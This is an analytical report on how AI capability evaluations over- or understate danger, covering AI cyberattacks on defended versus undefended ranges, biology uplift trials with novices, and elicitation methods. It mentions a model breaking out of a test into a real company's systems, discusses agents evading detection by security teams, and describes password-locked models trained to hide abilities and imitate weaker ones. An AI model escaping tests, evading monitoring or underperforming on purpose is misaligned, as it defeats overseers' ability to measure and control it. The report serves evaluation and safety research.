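According to Thesis9, AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling". A better scaffold, a larger budget or a human guide might improve them. But they are a floor only for networks like the one tested. GPT-6.2 Astra might do much worse than 12 out of 12 on a network with an alert security team.

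### Why speed matters once somebody is watching

A simple calculation shows how much an undefended range can hide. Suppose a security team has a constant chance per hour of noticing an intruder and throwing it out, and takes $\tau$ hours on average. An attack that needs $T$ hours finishes first with probability

$$P(\text{finish first}) = e^{-T/\tau}$$

If the team takes 24 hours on average, an attack lasting 15.4 hours, GPT-6.2 Astra's median, finishes first about 53% of the time. An attack lasting 42.6 hours, GPT-6 Astra's median, finishes first 17% of the time. Both models have a perfect score on Zero Energy, but GPT-6.2 Astra would be about three times as likely to succeed against this team. If the team averaged one hour, both models would almost always fail.

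These numbers are illustrative. A real team is more likely to notice some actions than others, and an agent that tried to stay hidden would probably work more slowly. But a modest security team may still not be very reassuring. If the attacker could move on to another company after each failure, then at a 17% success rate and $429 per attempt, each success would cost it at most about $2,500. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the figure would be about $320.

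### Putting a defender in the range

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues have measured what happens when somebody fights back. They ran attacks by Claude Opus 4.6 on the same networks with and without AI agents defending them. On two of these networks, each attack lasted an hour:

| Flags captured | No defender | One machine defended | All machines defended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network of 6 machines | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
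| Network of 30 machines | 20 of 30 | 18 to 21 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

Defending one machine made little difference because the attacker could use another just like it. Defending all of them stopped the attack completely, even when a single agent defended them, and cost $1.31 for the larger network.

That price is misleading because, on the larger network, the defenders blocked so much traffic that every server became unreachable. The score counted captured flags, so the defenders lost no points for locking out the company's customers along with the attacker. A real company could not run that way for long. Many attack ranges have the opposite fault, since they don't penalize the attacker for conspicuous activity. The one-hour limit also helped the defenders. Even unopposed, the attacker needed more than 20 minutes to capture its first flag, so delaying it until the hour ran out would have counted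 as a complete defense.

The researchers also used two professional training ranges with no fixed time limit. With no defender, the attacker took full control of a simulated corporate network in 4 hours and 11 minutes, compromising 11 machines. Against a defender running the same model, it still took full control, but needed 12 hours and 9 minutes and compromised six machines. The defender had changed the passwords but left its own monitoring system badly secured. A defender running a smaller model locked itself out after four hours, and the attacker compromised 11 machines, as many as with no defender.

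The other professional range simulates a healthcare provider and a government agency. Without a defender, the attacker compromised 16 machines in about 48 hours over several sessions. With a defender, attackers compromised none, but the researchers stopped them after less than seven hours. A fairer comparison is with the first undefended session, in which the attacker compromised three machines in just over four hours. Even that comparison is rough, because the researchers were still trying out different agent setups. In one of the defended sessions, they credit the network's existing protections more than the defender.

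The defenders knew the layout of their network and had administrators' passwords, which is fair because a real security team would have both. On the professional ranges, they also got 30 minutes to prepare before the attack. Whether this is fair is harder to judge, because a real team has had years to prepare but does not know when the attack will come.

The paper's summary reports that defenders cut attackers' success to between 0% and 55%. That range excludes the less effective defenses, including the smaller model that changed nothing on the corporate network. Several of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which developed the smaller model, or for the company that supplied the professional ranges. Most conditions had only one run. The experiment establishes that live defense can change a result from complete success to complete failure. It doesn't show how much to subtract from AISI's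 results, particularly since the attacker was Opus 4.6, a much weaker model than either Astra.

### Real products

Irregular's FrontierCyber test removes a different kind of artificiality. The targets are current commercial software and hardware, with no planted flaws. Irregular sorts the challenges by how hard it expects them to be:

| Success rate | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
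| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The difficulty labels are imperfect. Sol did about equally well on the first three levels, and Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones. Builders can control difficulty much more easily when they plant the flaw themselves.

Tests on real products can still make attacks easier than they would be in deployment. For one successful attack on a browser, Irregular had disabled a layer of protection that ordinary users have, so a complete attack would have needed another exploit. Another attack started from an app that already had permission to read the phone's messages.

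Irregular also ran a smaller set of 22 challenges, some of which tested evasion, the skill of avoiding detection. Astra averaged 100% in simulated network attacks, up from Sol's 94%, and 100% in finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85%. In evasion it scored 52%, almost the same as Sol's 51%. Astra solved 20 of the 22 challenges at least once, so the two it never solved must both have been evasion challenges. With so few challenges, the lack of progress in evasion could be partly chance. But if it is real, the models' scores on undefended ranges have been rising faster than their ability to attack a network that someone is watching.

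Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, while AISI thinks its results support OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the company's highest risk level. One of OpenAI's two alternative conditions for that level is that a model can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on "hardened targets", given only a broad goal. The disagreement is mostly about what counts as hardened. Zero Energy follows many good security practices, so it can reasonably count as hardened for OpenAI's purposes. A company with the same protections and a night shift of security staff would be a harder target.

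### Intrusions outside the laboratory

Real attackers face whatever defenses their victims have. In November 2025, Anthropic reported a cyber espionage campaign that Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes as the first large-scale one "conducted almost entirely by AI". Booz Allen, a consultancy that sells cybersecurity services, writes that AI can now carry out much of an intrusion, with people stepping in only at critical decision points. It also mentions August 2026 reports that suspected Chinese state hackers had used autonomous agents against several government organizations in an Asian country. In July 2026, a model broke out of a test and into another company's real systems.

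For most of the year, these were isolated cases. In September, Martin (2026) noted in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software companies were issuing security fixes at record rates but that attacks had not risen comparably. Two months later, Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC had seen a clear increase in AI-assisted attacks since September, affecting organizations in several sectors. One of the tools involved was reportedly used in an October attack that compromised the European Commission.

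The NCSC's account differs from AISI's description of Zero Energy. The attackers it describes exploited long-known weaknesses, and AI made them faster, more persistent and cheaper to operate without giving them new abilities. They mostly used ready-made attack software with either cheap open models or commercial models, to which they bought access from illegal resellers. The NCSC believes that ordinary good security would have prevented nearly all the attacks it has seen. It also says the attacks are easy to detect, though this could change if the makers of attack software worked harder to make it stealthy.

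This is the best available evidence that missing defenders matter, but the NCSC's reports omit attacks that nobody detected, so the attacks in them will always look easier to detect than attacks in general. Published cases are also a poor guide to success rates, because failed attempts attract less attention. And part of the increase may come from victims getting better at recognizing AI's involvement.

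### How much reassurance the missing defenders give

Results from undefended ranges overstate how well models would attack well-protected organizations. The defended ranges, Irregular's evasion scores and the NCSC's reports all support this conclusion. An evaluator who treated 12 out of 12 as a model's chance of breaking into a bank with a round-the-clock security team would seriously overestimate that chance.

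The missing defenders are still not a good reason to relax, because many small organizations have nobody watching their networks at night. For them, the undefended range is fairly realistic. It may even be harder to attack than their real networks, which are unlikely to have Zero Energy's protections. Attackers are also already succeeding against such organizations with weaker models than Astra.

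Progress has also been fast, with less than eight months between AISI's reports on The Last Ones and Zero Energy. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, quotes AISI's chief executive as saying that the institute had expected the new range to last "a lot longer". The jump from no successes for GPT-5.6 Sol to a perfect record for GPT-6 Astra probably exaggerates the change, because a run counts as solved only if the agent reaches the final goal, and AISI thinks Sol might have done so with more time or better prompting. AISI also cannot say precisely how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones. Still, anyone reassured in April by the lack of strong security controls on The Last Ones no longer had that reason for comfort by December. The remaining gap is the lack of a security team, and relying on it assumes that agents' ability to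 evade detection will improve more slowly than their other abilities have.

Defenders can use the same models, but perhaps not as quickly. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, expects AI to help attackers more in the short term because autonomous defense is not yet mature enough to rely on. The agents that protected 30 machines by making them all unreachable illustrate this problem. In its response to Zero Energy, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), the NCSC warns that AI progress changes the risks "for all organisations", which includes those with security teams.

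AISI said in April that it would build ranges with active monitoring, detection software on each machine and real-time incident response. Zero Energy has protective software but no one to respond. A useful next experiment would be to run GPT-6.2 Astra on the same network with a security team, tell the model to avoid detection, and record how far it gets before the team notices and how long the team takes to remove it.

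## From written biology tests to work at the bench

A biology experiment can fail even when nobody is trying to stop it. Cells die because someone left a bottle open, or a procedure yields nothing because of a mistake made two days earlier. Written biology tests leave these problems out. They describe an experiment in an expert's vocabulary, include the observations that matter and score the answer. A novice in a laboratory has to work accurately by hand, learn what the equipment does, notice when something has gone wrong and describe it well enough to get useful advice. A model that answers experts' questions well may therefore be of little help to someone who doesn't know what to ask. People using medical chatbots had a similar problem and often left out important symptoms.

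Until recently, evaluators had little evidence from laboratory work. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes an earlier trial by Anthropic, in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and the other also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Graders scored the written plans, so the trial did not test whether participants could carry them out.

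### What the Virology Capabilities Test measures

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which Götting and colleagues published in 2025, has 279 questions about laboratory methods and why experiments fail. Virology experts developed and reviewed the questions, which exclude explicitly hazardous material. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes that 172 of the questions require images and that the test measures knowledge relevant to risk, not the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish.

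Experts averaged about 22%, with 15 to 30 minutes per question and access to any resource except AI and their colleagues. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). The lead has since grown. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports that OpenAI's latest model scored about 61% on both the VCT and an updated version that is harder to answer with shortcuts.

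The scoring makes the experts look worse than they are. Each question lists between 4 and 10 statements, and an answer counts only if it picks out exactly the true ones. With six statements and independent errors, someone who judges 78% of statements correctly gets $0.78^6 \approx 23\%$ of the questions right, while someone who judges 92% correctly gets $0.92^6 \approx 61\%$. The models' lead is real, but scoring nearly three times as high does not mean they know three times as much. The questions also list the possible answers, whereas a novice with a failed experiment has to think of them.

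### Novices at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested whether novices could use this knowledge. It compared people who had AI models with people who had only the internet, on eight sets of computer-based tasks that took up to 13 hours each. Ten people without a science background did the written tasks, switching between the two conditions. Another 47 with science backgrounds and programming experience did the coding tasks, usually one each.

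On the VCT, novices scored 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with AI, above the experts' 22.2%. Novices with AI also beat the experts on two of the three other tests that had expert scores. Zhang and colleagues summarize the overall effect as "4.16× more accurate", with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. That figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy itself rose by a factor of about 3.5, from about 5% to just over 17%.

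AI did not help on one task set, a virology design challenge, where novices with AI averaged 53.4% and those without it averaged 58.2%. Everyone had received the published paper that documents the method, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this left AI with less to contribute. If so, oracle information can hide uplift even while raising everyone's score, because in an uplift study, unlike a test of a model alone, the control group receives it too. The evidence is imperfect because the researchers accidentally left a required part out of the participants' instructions and some models refused to help.

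On most tests, the best model working alone did better than novices using AI. In molecular biology, for example, it scored 49.2%, compared with 25.3% for the assisted novices. So even on tests that required no lab work, novices missed much of what the models could offer.

### Novices at the bench

Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the largest public trial of AI assistance in a biology laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people to use either the internet alone (76) or the internet and AI (77). Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The trial ran from June to August 2025, with 39 sessions of four hours each. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI before the random assignment.

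The AI group could use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4. The study by Zhang and colleagues also included many of these models, so the two studies come close to testing the same models in different settings.

The five tasks were to measure small volumes of liquid with a pipette, keep human cells alive over several generations, assemble pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), produce a harmless virus and measure an amount of RNA. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to work out the method, learn to use the equipment and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. The scientists who assessed their samples did not know which group had produced them.

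The primary outcome, which the researchers had registered in advance, was success at all three core tasks: cell culture, cloning and virus production. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports the rates for the individual tasks:

| Participants who succeeded | Internet only | Internet and AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All three core tasks (primary outcome) | 6.6% | 5.2% |
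| Cell culture | 55% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% |
| Pipetting | 78% | 82% |
| RNA measurement | 7% | 10% |

The primary result depends on only nine successes, five in the internet group and four in the AI group. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. With two more successes, the AI group would have had the higher rate.

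Among all 153 participants, the groups did not differ significantly on any individual task, though cell culture came close ($P = 0.059$). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the AI group did significantly better at cell culture (79.7% versus 62.5%). This is weaker evidence, because Hong and colleagues made several comparisons without correcting for their number, and excluding people who left can unbalance the groups. The AI group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. When the researchers divided the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

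Hong and colleagues then pooled all five tasks in a statistical model they chose after seeing the results. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% chance that the true effect was positive.

### What the null result rules out

Before the results came out, biology experts and people with strong forecasting records predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Only four of the 77 people in the AI group did, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 13% and rules out 27%. But the forecasts also implied that AI would multiply the success rate by 2.25, and that ratio is within the trial's uncertainty interval. The forecasters were clearly wrong about how many novices would succeed, but they may have been right about how much AI would help.

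An effect as large as the one on computer-based tasks is harder to reconcile with the trial. Multiplying the internet group's odds of success by 4.16 would give the AI group a success rate of about 23%, or roughly 17 people instead of four. The ratio of success rates would be about 3.4, outside the interval. So for models from mid-2025, the gain from AI on written and coding tasks did not fully carry over to completing a sequence of laboratory tasks in eight weeks.

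The trial cannot rule out that AI helped. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial of this size would have detected the effect only about 36% of the time. They had planned for success rates of 19% and 40%, but the actual rates were much lower, which left too few successes to compare.

The average can also hide what the most capable participants could do. Virus production required success at cell culture, so anyone who succeeded at both cloning and virus production had finished all three core tasks. If success at those two tasks had been unrelated, 2% to 3% of participants would have finished all three. The actual figures were two to three times as high, so the same few people tended to succeed at each task. Only nine participants finished all three, so the trial provides very little evidence about whether AI helps such people more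 or less than it helps others.

### Bad advice and unskilled hands

A popular explanation for the result is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, or know-how that is hard to put into words. The trial partly supports this. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show careful handling.

But the pattern across tasks does not fit a simple version of this explanation. Cell culture, which experts expected to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor, was easier than expected, and AI seemed to help with it most. AI helped least with cloning, even though participants could do the first step, choosing the right pieces of DNA and a way to join them, entirely on a computer.

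Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined the conversations and laboratory notebooks behind the cloning results. Sixty people in the AI group had requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having requested the right ones. But many had ordered several pieces of DNA and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had a workable plan in their last attempt, and 12 succeeded:

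$$\frac{12}{60} = \frac{29}{60} \times \frac{12}{29} \approx 0.48 \times 0.41$$

About as large a share of people therefore failed at planning as at the bench. The models often gave wrong advice at the planning stage. If all 60 had started with a workable plan and 41% had then succeeded, about 25 of the 77 people in the AI group (32%) would have completed the task. This estimate is probably too high, because people who chose the right plan may also have been better at the bench. Still, it suggests that better advice alone could have produced a noticeable effect.

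In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) object to treating tacit knowledge as a single obstacle. They estimate that a beginner can learn manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, and can learn to follow a whole procedure and recognize common failures in weeks to months. They estimate that diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience. Their argument that inexperience is a weak safeguard is convincing for manual techniques, and the trial's cell culture results fit it. It is less convincing for whole projects, since more than nine in ten participants failed to complete even the three core tasks.

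The participants' skill with AI is another possible cause. They sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% never uploaded an image, which can show a problem that a beginner cannot describe. More practice might have helped, but people who used AI more or uploaded more images were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture, so encouraging heavier use would not necessarily have changed the result.

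### What newer models change

The models tested in the trial were already dated when its results came out in February 2026. One of the trial's researchers reports, in an account published by METR, that four new frontier models launched during the trial. The trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year. The researcher proposes running such a trial every six months to check whether evaluators are still interpreting the quicker written tests correctly.

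Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the mistakes that had misled participants, and coped better with badly written questions. A repeat of the trial would therefore probably show greater uplift, but the models still have trouble planning whole experiments. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) asked models for complete cloning designs, and the best of them, GPT-6 Astra, scored 30.6% overall. On 50 tasks that required a full procedure, it passed 27% of the time, though it solved 36 of them at least once in ten attempts. An expert might be able to pick out the good attempt, but a novice would have more trouble, because the failures were seldom about basic facts and often came from flawed judgment, such as leaving out a control (a comparison sample that shows whether a step worked).

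Diagnosing real experiments is also harder than reading published figures. Charts and images selected for scientific papers may lack the ambiguity of everyday results, so OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces a test built from 100 routine laboratory tasks. The expert's folder at PharmaCo had the same problem, because somebody had already removed the confusing material.

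AI can also help people who already have laboratory skills. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (December 2025) reported that GPT-5 had found changes that made a cloning procedure 79 times as efficient, which is useful to someone who can already carry out the procedure. The novice trial did not test this kind of uplift, so its null result is not evidence against it.

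Developers now make stronger claims about help to novices than the trial supported. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but cannot replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones. It describes this assessment as somewhat uncertain. The judgment is consistent with the trial, because the model is more than a year newer and "meaningfully help" is a lower bar than completing the work. But it is a developer's overall assessment, and a randomized bench trial of the same model would be better evidence of how much the model helps novices.

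### Easier and harder than real misuse

Participants in the trial had a fully equipped laboratory, a stock of materials and safety officers on hand. They did not have to buy anything, avoid suspicion or set up a workplace. The researchers also simplified some tasks and kept them separate, so nobody had to carry one product through the whole sequence. Scientists generally consider the virus used in the trial simpler to make than influenza. All of this raised the success rate in both groups.

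The effect on uplift is less obvious. Let $g$ be the chance that someone obtains a working laboratory and materials, and $p$ the chance that they then succeed at the bench. With AI compared to without it, the ratio of overall success rates is

$$\frac{g_{\text{AI}}}{g_{\text{internet}}} \times \frac{p_{\text{AI}}}{p_{\text{internet}}}$$

The trial estimated only the second fraction. If AI doesn't help people obtain a laboratory, the first fraction is 1 and the ratio stays the same, although far fewer people succeed in either group. If AI does help them obtain one, the trial understates the ratio.

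Other conditions made the trial harder than real misuse. Participants had 156 hours in total, worked alone, and could not study between sessions or ask anyone for help. A determined person could take a year, recruit a partner with laboratory experience or start with a biology degree. More time would raise success rates, but not necessarily uplift. If AI mainly helps people learn faster, as the cell culture results suggest, an internet-only group with another six months might catch up.

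Refusals were probably not a major handicap, because the developers had switched off the classifiers that detect and block dangerous requests. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of people using AI gave no sign of trouble with safeguards. Someone using a public model today would be refused more often. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that the widely available version, Fable, has strong biology safeguards, and SecureBio found that GPT-6.2 Astra with its full safeguards refused every request in one high-risk test. SecureBio's 61% score on the VCT excludes refused answers, so it does not measure the help an ordinary user would get.

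Causing harm also takes more than success at the bench. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters what they would conclude if a future version of the trial found a fivefold uplift. They associated that result with a doubled likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

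## How weak elicitation makes tests understate capability

Hong and colleagues suggest that one reason their participants gained so little is that beginners may not know how to get the best out of an AI model. Professional evaluators can have the same problem. Their score measures only what they got from the model, and a more skilled or patient user may get more.

### How a capable model fails a test

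METR's 2024 elicitation guidelines list many ways an agent can fail for reasons that have little to do with its ability. It may refuse because the task looks harmful, or because it wrongly assumes it cannot use the internet. A bug may cut off part of its instructions. Its tools may not work, or it may ignore a good tool and keep using a bad one. It may wait for approval when no one is there to give it, or do only part of the task and suggest that someone else finish it. It may also run out of tokens, or submit an answer without checking it, even though most of its tokens remain.

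These losses compound. Suppose a model could complete 60% of the tasks in a test, but it refuses 10% of them, meets a broken tool in 10% of the rest and runs out of tokens on 20% of what remains. If these problems strike easy and hard tasks alike, its score is

$$0.60 \times 0.90 \times 0.90 \times 0.80 \approx 0.39$$

Someone who removes the refusals, repairs the tools and raises the token limit gains 21 points from the same model.

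Test design can also make evaluators underestimate capability. Evaluators who allow one attempt may badly underestimate what someone could do with fifty. If they test the model only as the developer released it, they miss what fine-tuning could add. Scaffolds keep improving after a model's release, so a score that was right on the day of the test can be too low a year later.

### What enhancements were worth in 2023 and 2024

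*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) was the first broad attempt to measure these effects. It surveyed published results on techniques that improve a model after its main training. The survey covered tools, prompts, scaffolds, methods for choosing among several answers, and better data for fine-tuning.

Benchmarks use different units, so the survey converted each improvement into computation. Take a model trained with an amount of computation $C$, and suppose that with some technique it does as well as a model trained with a larger amount $C'$ does without it. The compute-equivalent gain is

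$$\text{CEG} = \frac{C'}{C}$$

Toolformer, for example, is a model with 6.7 billion parameters that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and was trained with about 20 times as much computation, on several tests of facts and mathematics. On those tests, learning to use tools therefore helped more than a roughly 20-fold increase in training computation would have.

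Most of the techniques Davidson and colleagues studied for improving trained models raised performance more than a fivefold increase in training computation would. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, so people who could not afford to train a leading model might still be able to improve one. Davidson and colleagues therefore suggested a safety buffer, in which developers take precautions before a model's measured abilities reach a dangerous level.

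The individual figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and a calculator that gives a twentyfold increase on arithmetic may give none on other tasks. They also could not say how much several techniques would help in combination. Developers now build many of these techniques, such as step-by-step reasoning and tool use, into their models before release, so applying them again would add much less today.

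METR measured the effect directly in 2024, using 195 fairly easy tasks in programming, research and general reasoning. It compared several versions of GPT-4 and several scaffolds:

| Agent | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4 before OpenAI's post-training, simplest scaffold | 5% |
| GPT-4 after post-training (June 2023 version), simplest scaffold | 30% |
| The same June 2023 version, METR's best scaffold | 38% |

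Post-training turns a raw text predictor into a useful assistant. OpenAI's post-training added 26 points to agents' scores, about as much as METR's best agent gained from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4. METR's own work added only 8 points, which was not statistically significant. Its best scaffold had extra tools and generated eight possible actions at every step. A second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, scored these actions, and the agent took the one with the highest score.

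METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to improve an agent dramatically once its developer has trained it competently. But METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's restricted service and left many obvious techniques untried. It was easier to make the agent worse. With the same model, two popular public scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's simplest scaffold.

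METR gave each agent 500,000 tokens per task. That was enough for the models of the time, because their success rates had stopped rising by that number of tokens.

### Token budgets that run out too soon

Half a million tokens is far too few for recent models. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which describes joint work with Irregular in early 2026, found that new models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators usually allowed. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when it raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A run at the higher limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, so attackers don't need to be rich to use this extra ability. The cost is mainly a problem for evaluators, who have to repeat many tasks many times.

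Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. With $T$ for the budget, $T_0$ for a starting budget and $b$ for the gain per doubling,

$$P(T) = P(T_0) + b \log_2 \frac{T}{T_0}$$

AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. An evaluator who stopped at 2 million tokens would have reported 5%. The success rate rises 25 percentage points over 4.6 doublings of the token budget, or about 5.4 points per doubling. If that trend continued, reaching 60% would take about 2.4 billion tokens. A run of that length would cost nearly $500 if the cost rose in proportion from $10 at 50 million tokens.

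Making several short attempts is sometimes a better use of tokens than making one long attempt. Twenty-five attempts at 2 million tokens each use as many as one attempt at 50 million. If each short attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, at least one would succeed 72% of the time, compared with 30% for the single long attempt. But the 5% may instead come from a few easy tasks that the model nearly always solves. If the rest need more than 2 million tokens, no number of short attempts would solve them. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* found that spreading tokens over several attempts helped most with self-contained questions and least when the agent had to keep working in one environment.

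A fixed token limit understates capability most on long tasks, which need more tokens. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed The Last Ones, a simulated network attack, with fewer than 30 million tokens. On AISI's shorter hacking tasks, the best models' 80% time horizon was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. A low limit also makes progress look slower, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. For models released over the previous year, horizons grew about 60% faster when AISI measured them at the higher limit. The horizons are approximate because AISI had timed experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

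Nobody has found a token budget that is always large enough. When AISI ran the cyberattack test The Last Ones with a limit of 100 million tokens in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was still making progress at the limit. GPT-5.5 had not leveled off either, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. But *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* reports that a newer version of Mythos did level off within 100 million tokens, after completing most of the attack on average. A model can also level off because it can get no further, as apparently happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest of the five models in that paper's comparison.

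The same paper measured how much six models gained in other fields when evaluators went beyond the usual budget:

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget tried | Average gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
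| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The two programming tests were unlikely to show much gain from a larger token budget, because their usual budgets were already large and the new ones were less than twice as big. HealthBench is more informative, since a budget over 600 times larger made almost no difference. AISI thinks extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running a program, and help little when it gets no useful feedback.

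Some of these gains depend on information that a user would not have. The models could submit up to 999 answers per run, and a run counted as a success if any answer was right. In half the runs, the models also received feedback on whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. A researcher with an unsolved question would not have such feedback, but a hacker would, because a successful attack gives access to the machine. The hacking results are therefore a better guide to real use than the exam results.

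Even without feedback, giving credit for any correct submission assumes that the user can tell it from the wrong ones. Scores on most of the tests fell when the researchers counted only the first or last submission. The fall was largest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

### METR's procedure for finding lost ability

METR's guidelines set out how evaluators can look for ability that a test has missed:

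1. Fine-tune the model to follow instructions and use tools, and give it the best scaffold available.
2. Run the agent on a development set, a group of tasks that the evaluators may study as closely as they like. Read the failures, improve the agent and repeat.
3. Run the improved agent on a test set of different tasks. This shows whether the improvements work in general or only on the tasks that inspired them.
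4. Sort the remaining failures, and correct the ones that say nothing about ability.
5. Add a safety margin for improvements that other people may make later.

The sorting in step 4 uses three categories. A spurious failure has an easy fix that would work on almost any task, such as removing a refusal or repairing a crashed tool. A real failure, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical idea, has no obvious fix. A tradeoff has a fix that would help on this task but might hurt on others. For example, an agent may check every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens, but telling it to check less would cause mistakes on other tasks.

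Evaluators correct all spurious failures, either by fixing the problem and rerunning the task or by counting the run as a success. They leave real failures uncorrected, after trying to reduce them on the development set. They may correct tradeoffs or leave them.

The adjusted score depends heavily on the evaluators' judgment. Suppose an agent succeeds in 40 of 100 runs, and the evaluators find 15 spurious failures, 10 tradeoffs and 35 real failures. If they count the spurious failures as successes, the score is 55%. If they also count the tradeoffs as successes, it is 65%. A colleague who thought half the spurious failures showed a real weakness would report about 48%.

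METR offers some tests to narrow disagreement over which failures are spurious. A spurious failure should be one that an attentive person without special expertise could notice and correct. It should also recur in the same direction, as when an agent always assumes that the task is easier than it is. An outside reviewer can read the records and check how the failures were classified. METR also suspects bias if decisions to exclude or repeat runs lower the total score, since a developer usually has an interest in a low score.

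Evaluators must also judge when to stop improving the agent. METR's evaluation protocol requires them to declare that they know of no easy way for another team to "rapidly and predictably improve" the result, but they do not have to rule out that a team trying 100 strategies would find one. The protocol is more exact about the token budget, which must be at least twice what human labor on the task would cost. If the 95% interval for a model's score includes a danger threshold, evaluators must either run more trials until it no longer does or treat the model as over the threshold.

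METR called its elicitation advice "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses". When it published the guidelines, it had not yet run a full evaluation this way or confirmed that the three kinds of failure behave as described. In its guide to the method, METR hoped that a small, experienced team could finish the elicitation within a month, but warned that correcting failures by hand is labor-intensive.

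The safety margin is the least settled part, because METR had only rough estimates of how much capability others might add. In 2024, models were weak enough that this didn't matter much. METR judged that a model with a horizon score below one hour was unlikely to pose a substantial risk of catastrophe through autonomous action, even if its developer then scaled it up fourfold. The best public models now have horizons far longer than an hour, so that judgment doesn't cover them.

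### Hiding an ability to see who can find it

Evaluators seldom know how much ability they have missed, so they can't easily tell whether their elicitation methods work. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, solved this by hiding an ability on purpose. They trained models of about 7 billion parameters to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password, using the model's score with the password as the benchmark for full recovery.

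Fine-tuning on a single good worked solution was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability on programming and mathematics problems. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, probably because a one-letter answer contains much less information than a full solution. Training on one subject often unlocked others, even when the researchers had locked each with a different password.

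The quality of the examples mattered. When a weaker model supplied them, the locked model outperformed that model but often stayed well below its own hidden capability, and more examples did not close the gap.

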